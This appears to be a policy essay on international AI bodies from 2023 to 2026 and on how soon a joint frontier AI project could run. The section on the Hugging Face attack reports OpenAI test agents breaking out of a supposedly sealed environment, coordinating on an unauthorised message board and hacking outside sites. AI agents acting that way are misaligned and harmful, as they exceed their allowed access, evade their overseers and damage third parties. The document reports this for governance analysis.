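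## International bodies for AI, 2023 to 2026

Until the summer of 2026, governments that set up international bodies for AI were not responding to a disaster. The closest thing to a trigger was the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022. It alarmed many ministers but did no obvious damage that one country could blame on another. In July 2026 OpenAI's software attacked another company, and eleven weeks later the United States and China promised to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

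### The United Nations settles for a panel

In June 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. That October he appointed a 39-member advisory body. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), did not recommend an agency for the time being. It proposed more modest measures, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small office in the UN secretariat.

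The report also found that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives outside the UN, while about a hundred states had joined none. Governments discussed the matter at the UN's Summit of the Future that month. Chesterman (2026), a lawyer who was the advisory body's principal researcher, recalls in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

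On 22 September 2024 the UN Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly evidence summary that must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. Both deal only with non-military AI.

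The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States objected that the panel went beyond the UN's competence. The resolution had scheduled the first Dialogue for July 2026 in Geneva, where the panel was to present its first report. Even on schedule, that report would come more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

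The obvious model for an AI panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects doubts about copying it. The climate panel followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments, whereas researchers still disagree about many of the risks of AI. AI companies also hold much of the data that an AI panel would want, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission.

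These objections seem right about the panel's reports but less damaging to the case for having a panel. A group that governments already accept could establish the facts quickly after an accident, which Wilkinson and colleagues think helped in 2008 and was missing during COVID-19. The American vote makes this harder, because most of the leading companies are American.

### A treaty that needs five ratifications

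The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its negotiating committee started work in 2022, months before ChatGPT, so no crisis triggered the treaty. Countries outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the talks. Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius.

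The Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, and takes effect a little over three months after the fifth. A year after the signing ceremony in Vilnius, no signatory had ratified it. The European Union signed on behalf of its 27 members, so the three Council ratifications will probably come from the other 19 members, such as Norway or Britain, and no single one of them can block the treaty. Lack of urgency explains the delay better than the ratification rules do. The Chernobyl notification convention needed three consents and had them within a day or so of opening for signature, five months after the accident.

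Governments that join the treaty must make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's rules or take other suitable measures. They may exempt national security, and the treaty mostly does not cover research on unreleased systems, so it would have little effect on a laboratory training a new model.

### The testing institutes

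In November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both governments moved quickly because they put the new staff inside existing departments. Britain converted a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. Japan followed in February 2024, and in Seoul on 21 May 2024 a group of governments declared they would link such institutes in a network.

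The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. American, British and Singaporean staff had already run the same tests on one of Meta's models to see how far their results agreed. Small differences in how testers phrase a question can change a model's score, and governments can't rely on one another's tests until they know how large these effects are. The meeting took place a year after the Bletchley summit and two years after ChatGPT's release. The Financial Stability Forum also first met about two years after the crisis that prompted it, which began with the Thai devaluation.

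The political focus moved away from safety almost at once. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, was about AI "action", and according to Chesterman many attendees compared it to a trade show. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes kept testing models, so the new names matter less than they first appeared to. But the institutes still have no right to examine unreleased models and can do so only when the developer lets them.

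### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. On 20 July, it concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, OpenAI later acknowledged that agents had also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

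Some heads of AI companies then asked for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to take in evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

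Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, but the briefing created no obligations. The Council could in principle have imposed binding obligations on every member state, as it did in 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks. However, the United States can veto any such resolution, and it had voted against even the scientific panel.

Washington chose a voluntary arrangement instead. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. It has no legal force. Speaking at a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence",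 is his administration's name for AI.)

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States started talking about AI just before the Council's briefing. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that, according to a 24 September statement by China's commerce ministry, the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks. Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent led it. The governments used an existing negotiation, with its own officials and calendar, as the G7 and the OECD had done. This also ties the AI talks to a tariff dispute.

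At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said the next round would be in November (*Urgent*, 2026), while the White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

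Neither announcement said what counts as an incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. According to the researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, this matters because if agents like OpenAI's got into sensitive Chinese systems, Washington would need some way to convince Beijing that it was not attacking on purpose.

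*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out the Chinese side's list of what to settle next. It cited a person involved in the talks as saying that time had been very short in September. The two governments would try to agree on how to grade risks, beginning with what makes a loss of control "serious". They would then have to decide which events to report, how fast, with what information, and what would follow if a government failed to report. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's experts answered much the same questions in four weeks, but they had voluntary guidelines to start from, and China and the United States have no such text.

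In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent still described the alert channel as something the two countries would create, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted them to exchange methods for testing models before release. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

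Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent told an American broadcaster afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance. The reported commitment was also not entirely new, since Xi and President Biden had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

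The promised round of the dialogue was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese newspaper report, gave its date as 27 November, with preparations running through the trade talks. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in a Chinese financial outlet, still described the round as due that month. In the article, Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

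### Who has power over a developer

None of these bodies can order a company to do anything. The UN panel can only report, the Council of Europe's convention would bind states rather than companies, and the institutes depend on invitations. The companies accepted their duties under the White House accord and could drop them. The US–China channel would at most let a government learn of an accident after it had happened.

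The European Commission is the closest thing to an exception. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The Act covers models on the European market and mostly excludes research before release. Although the EU already had its own legislature and courts, the Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

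Single governments have more reach than any of the new bodies. Chesterman argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and supplies such as chips, while a few private companies decide what to build and when to release it. The November chip rules illustrate these state powers, since an American department could change, by itself, what computing power Chinese developers could rent abroad. A government willing to do that to a foreign company could do something similar to a domestic one, so governments lack willingness more than legal power.

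### Whether 2026 was a trigger

| Stage | UN scientific panel | Council of Europe convention | Network of testing institutes | US–China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 30 Nov 2022, ChatGPT | None | 30 Nov 2022, ChatGPT | 11 Jul 2026, Hugging Face attack |
| Commitment | 22 Sep 2024 (22) | 2022 | 21 May 2024 (18) | 25 Sep 2026 (2) |
| Founding text | 26 Aug 2025 (33) | 17 May 2024 | 21 May 2024 (18) | None announced by mid-November |
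| Legal start | 26 Aug 2025 (33) | None by September 2025 | None, informal | None |
| First operation | First report due July 2026 (43 to 44) | None by September 2025 | November 2024, first joint test (24) | Not yet created on 10 November 2026 |

The figures in brackets are months since the trigger. The Hugging Face attack looks like a trigger for the incident channel, because the commitment came within eleven weeks of the attack and the channel deals with the problem the attack exposed.

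The attack was probably not the only cause. Chesterman, citing an article from early June, observed that worries about cybersecurity were already changing governments' attitudes in mid-2026, after Anthropic previewed a model with strong hacking skills. Trump and Xi had also met in Beijing in May, and the two governments would have needed something to announce at a second summit. Without the attack, the channel might have had a vaguer purpose or come a few months later, though this is a guess. But the attack would probably not have led to any agreement by September if the two governments had not already been meeting about trade.

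The events of 2026 have not so far led to anything stronger than a channel. Chesterman thinks that major changes to international institutions require a crisis on the scale of the world wars or Hiroshima. The Chernobyl conventions suggest that a smaller crisis can be enough when the new duties are light, but the attack was fairly minor compared with Chernobyl. It hurt one company badly and a few others slightly, killed nobody, and left no fallout for other countries to measure. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

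Smaller agreements may still spread. Australia and China agreed in November to set up their own dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制*. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to produce a final text on reporting nuclear accidents. The Hugging Face attack will be five months past in mid-December 2026, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

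## How soon a joint frontier AI project could be running

A channel for reporting AI incidents needs officials at each end and an agreed list of what to report, whereas a joint frontier AI project needs data centres, engineers and a great deal of money. Its members would also have to trust one another with whatever it built. Earlier institutions are a good guide to how long some of that work takes, but the rest has almost no precedent.

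### What the project needs before it can start

Forethought has described in unusual detail what a joint project would require. The project's nine founding members would be the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, share the cost, and forbid frontier training outside the project.

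The voting rules would probably be the hardest part of the founding text. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own would receive 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments, companies and individuals. Only governments would vote. The United States could take ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

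The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' consent. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, governments would hold the other 77, and the United States, with 52, would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds. It could then take the major decisions alone as well. This is probably an oversight in a document whose author expects most of the specifics to be wrong. But eight governments would want to correct it, and negotiators spend months on clauses like this.

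The historical cases are good evidence of how long it takes to agree on a founding text. The euro area's rescue company had the quickest, at one month, and the UN Charter was the slowest, at 43 months counted from Pearl Harbor.

The historical cases are a weaker guide to funding. Forethought expects the largest training run, the computation that produces a new model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. Based on their shares, the United States would owe at least $520 billion of that and the other founders at least $150 billion. The euro governments promised guarantees of 440 billion euros over a weekend, so governments can commit sums of that order in an emergency, but they hoped never to have to pay, whereas an AI project would spend the money. Britain gave its testing institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than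 the major private laboratories spend in a week.

Few of the earlier institutions had to build anything on the scale of a frontier data centre. Intelsat, whose structure Forethought borrows, is the most encouraging precedent. Governments signed its interim agreements in August 1964, and its first satellite, Early Bird, was in orbit the following April. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the satellite before the governments signed. An AI project could likewise begin with data centres its contractor already runs.

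Forethought wants half of the computing capacity outside the United States, with switches that let the leaders of every founding country shut the data centres down. The United States already hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers, so the other founders would have to build most of their half. Build times vary widely. In 2024, xAI equipped its first large cluster in about four months in an existing factory, but a site that needs its own power station can take years.

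The project would get staff quickly if it hired a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because the company's engineers would come with the contract. Recruiting from scratch is slower, as the IMF and the IAEA found. Choosing the company would be a major decision, and the firms not chosen would have to stop their own frontier work.

There is no useful lead time for security against theft. Forethought wants models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". It proposes encrypting the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and giving each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. It says this depends on whether engineers can make the scheme work, and that involving more countries could make secrets harder to keep.

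The IAEA is the nearest precedent for checking that no member runs a rival effort, and it is discouraging because the agency did not apply its first safeguards until five or six years after Eisenhower's speech. Forethought would require permission for any training run above 10^27 computing operations, and oversight to verify that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. A large data centre is harder to hide than a few kilograms of plutonium because it uses as much electricity as a town, but an inspector inside one can't see what the chips are computing.

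### What forecasters expect

Forecasters date different events, so their figures mean little without definitions. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave mid-2028 as Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, meaning he thinks it is as likely to arrive before then as after. His previous median was late 2029. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), a news item about the update.

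Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their AI timelines slightly in August and changed their method. They had been extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete, but they did not know how long those tasks would have to be for AI to count as an automated coder. They now preferred to start from how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as productive, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double.

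A much larger revision followed on 5 November, when METR published the findings of four of its researchers who had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR said that any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it.

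Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution was a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Their August model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. Their estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

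They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The underlying evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary and METR depends on the company for access. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

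Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more sceptical. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their employees work with AI, which suggest that it handles far shorter tasks there than in benchmark tests. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since METR's estimate rests on well-specified tests, where AI does best, and Naam had little data from Anthropic.

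Other forecasters expect AGI much later. On 26 July 2026, the forecast on the website Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for a weaker version. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80 per cent likely, the experts' median date was 2050, and skilled amateur forecasters said 2047. The typical expert therefore sees roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

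| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Months from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | 0 to 11 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | 18 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 19 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | 42 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 69 |
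| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | About 280 |

The institute's definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues' white-collar milestone is even more demanding, so definitions can't explain a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving. The panel answered six months before METR's report, and the institute itself said that recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

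### A trigger in January 2027

Suppose an event in January 2027 persuades governments to found the project. The table compares four legal routes with the forecasts, using the lead time of an earlier case for each route. The figures show how many months before each forecast date the body would start operating, and a minus sign means it would start after that date.

| Route | Earlier case | Lead time | End of 2027 (11 months) | Mid-2028 (18) | Mid-2030 (42) | October 2032 (69) |
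|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council resolution | Resolution 1373 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 38 | 65 |
| Company with state guarantees | Euro rescue company | 9 | 2 | 9 | 33 | 60 |
| Small-group treaty | European Stability Mechanism | 31 | −20 | −13 | 11 | 38 |
| Universal treaty, faster case | United Nations | 50 | −39 | −32 | −8 | 19 |
| Universal treaty, slower case | Pandemic Agreement | Over 81 | Below −70 | Below −63 | Below −39 | Below −12 |

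If AGI does not arrive until 2050, there is more than enough time for every route. If the shortest forecasts are right, only a resolution or a company would be ready in time. A resolution could order states to stop unauthorised training, but it could not build a laboratory, and the United States and China could each veto it. A company could raise money and sign contracts, as the euro area's company did, but it could not bind anyone who had not joined.

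The slowdown in frontier development that Dario Amodei called for in September would change some of these results. If it gave one extra year, a small-group treaty would still miss mid-2028 by a month, and a treaty at the pace of the United Nations would be four months early for mid-2030. With two extra years, the small-group treaty would be four months early even for the end of 2027. A universal treaty would still be late for every date before mid-2030. The slowdown would first need agreement among companies, and probably among governments.

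The table's timings are optimistic for two reasons. They apply only if the founders reach an agreement, and many negotiations end without one, as American trade talks often have. They also run only to first operation, which for the euro company meant making a loan. If an AI project needed another year to secure its data centres and train a model, a company would be ready after 21 months, too late for mid-2028. The small-group treaty would take 43 months and miss mid-2030 by a month.

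Forethought's plan could also shorten the time available. The project would run training three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it leads its competitors by enough that it can stop when it needs to. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

Each month that passes before a trigger delays the project by a month. If the event came in January 2028 instead, only six months would remain before mid-2028, and the company would also be late.

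### What to prepare, and when

Most people who have published on this question assume that a crisis will have to come first, and they differ over what governments should have ready when it does. Chesterman is the most pessimistic. He thinks major change requires a crisis, and he also warns that we may not have time for the slow process by which experts turn proposals into accepted rules.

He does allow that governments sometimes act quickly, citing the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in May 1985, and the protocol took effect about 43 months later, in January 1989, without any deaths having been needed to prompt it. Governments had already adopted a framework convention two months before the scientists published. At the same pace, a trigger in January 2027 would lead to a treaty taking effect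 in August 2030, too late for Lifland's April forecast but well before the Metaculus date.

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues against building institutions before there is political demand for them. He says the United States needs little from other countries on AI, and that governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is while they negotiate. He points to the EU's AI Act, which officials began as technical market regulation. Once AI became a political issue, heads of government took over the Act, reopened its compromises and nearly abandoned it. He expects governments to reach narrow deals in late-night crisis meetings, and wants experts to keep short, modular proposals ready for those meetings.

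The earlier cases mostly support him on institutions. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which no crisis prompted, went a year without any ratifications, and the euro governments had to rewrite the European Stability Mechanism's treaty soon after signing it. Early drafts were more successful, including the State Department's draft for a world organisation and the IAEA's guidelines on nuclear accidents.

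But narrow proposals would not create a joint project. Leicht's models are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited fleets, and the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme. In both, governments agreed to restrain themselves or another country, and neither agreement required them to build anything together.

Wilkinson and colleagues also want texts ready, but as treaty frameworks. In calm times, governments would agree on the scope, main duties and wording, and leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty for later. Each framework would come in modules, so leaders could choose the parts that fitted the crisis.

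This would probably work for rules on reporting accidents, but for a joint project the deferred questions are most of the agreement. Deferring them left the Security Council without its troops and the Pandemic Agreement still without its annex. Wilkinson and colleagues also advise giving the national testing institutes formal powers to act in a crisis. That seems more useful to a future project, which would need inspectors who already knew how to test a model.

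Forethought goes furthest and proposes designing the whole project now, in case leaders suddenly want one. A draft can't make a legislature act faster, as the IMF's planners found. If a good draft still saved 12 of the 31 months a small-group treaty takes, the treaty would take 19 months and miss mid-2028 by one month. A one-year slowdown would move that date to mid-2029 and leave 11 months to spare. On the shorter forecasts, a treaty would therefore need both preparation and a slowdown.

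Leaders in Washington may think AI matters about as much as electricity or the internet did, or they may expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a rapidly increasing rate. The author thinks the first view is more probable, but a joint project is likelier under the second, because governments would accept much larger costs. Leaders who change their minds only when the signs are unmistakable would have the least time left, which is a good reason to have a draft ready. Forethought has no current plans to develop this draft further.

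A companion note summarised in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a convention that would begin when AI crossed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the consequences. After Chernobyl, the IAEA's experts drafted treaties in a month, but their subjects were narrow and they had guidelines to copy. The AI treaties would still need consent from parliaments, so either the pause would have to last much longer or governments would have to apply the treaties provisionally.

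Other plans are more gradual. Another note in the series suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. Companies would object less to this, but the author is unsure whether developers could separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones. Lifland and colleagues propose that the whole industry pause first and governments negotiate afterwards. A few allied countries could also found a company and later replace it with a treaty organisation, as the euro countries did.

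Small institutions have usually been quick to set up, but some gained strong powers slowly, as the Financial Action Task Force did, or stayed provisional for decades, as GATT did. The European Stability Mechanism replaced the European Financial Stability Facility much sooner, but the Facility's authority to lend was due to expire. Founders of a joint AI project who wanted a similar transition would do well to write an expiry date into the first agreement.

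### Whether AI is different

Private companies own frontier AI technology. In 1946 the bomb belonged to a government, so negotiators could at least offer to hand it over. Governments can still restrict the companies, but those restrictions may not last. Chesterman gives the example of the export controls that the Biden administration placed on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, which the next administration declined to enforce and moved to rescind. A joint project that depended on such powers could lose them after one election, so a long contract with its developer or a law would make it more secure.

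A contract would be much faster. Forethought thinks companies might welcome the work because the project would pay for larger training runs than they could afford. That is plausible for the firm that wins the contract, but the others would lose their most valuable business, and they have the money and lawyers to resist.

The need for rivals to join is a more serious difficulty, and the Baruch Plan failed because of it. In Forethought's proposal, the founding countries would start without China and invite it to join later, leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. Any country that stopped frontier training would receive a share of the profits, cheap use of some models and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

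The IMF also started and operated without a rival, the Soviet Union. But the AI project is meant to have at least a short monopoly on AGI so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and it would lose that monopoly if a rival kept training. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China can't accept outside inspection of its own weights and training. The lead times in the table might therefore be right for an allied project but far too short for one that included China. The Soviet Union didn't begin to support the IAEA's safeguards until eight years after it joined the talks on the agency's statute.

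Governments also disagree about the danger. In 2010 any finance minister could look up the price of Greek bonds, and in 1986 anyone with a Geiger counter could measure fallout. With AI, serious forecasters differ by more than twenty years, and a company has redacted the most important new evidence. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

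Leicht illustrates how little attention governments were paying by noting that India and the EU did not bargain hard over their places when the United States sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. The events of 2026 have probably made governments somewhat more attentive. A small group may also have less need for a shared fear, since the founders of Intelsat wanted telephone calls and revenue. Forethought's case for the project in its milder scenario also rests mainly on sharing the cost.

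AI might shorten the work by drafting clauses, translating them and checking one treaty against another, but drafting was seldom the slow part. If software had done the IAEA experts' month of drafting in a day, the treaty would still have entered into force five months after Chernobyl instead of six. AI might also help to find a compromise that every government could accept, which would save more time, but nobody has yet shown this in a negotiation with comparable stakes.

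Verification is the more promising use. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, surveys ways of using AI to monitor treaties on subjects from arms control to the environment. An AI inspector could in principle read a company's training records and report only whether the company had broken a rule, without any foreign official seeing its secrets. The governments would have to trust the inspector, and the most capable one would probably come from a country or company under inspection. Leicht thinks verification technology has improved, but not enough for governments this suspicious to trust it. Testing such a system until both Washington and Beijing trusted its results could easily take longer than the one-month pause in Forethought's convention.
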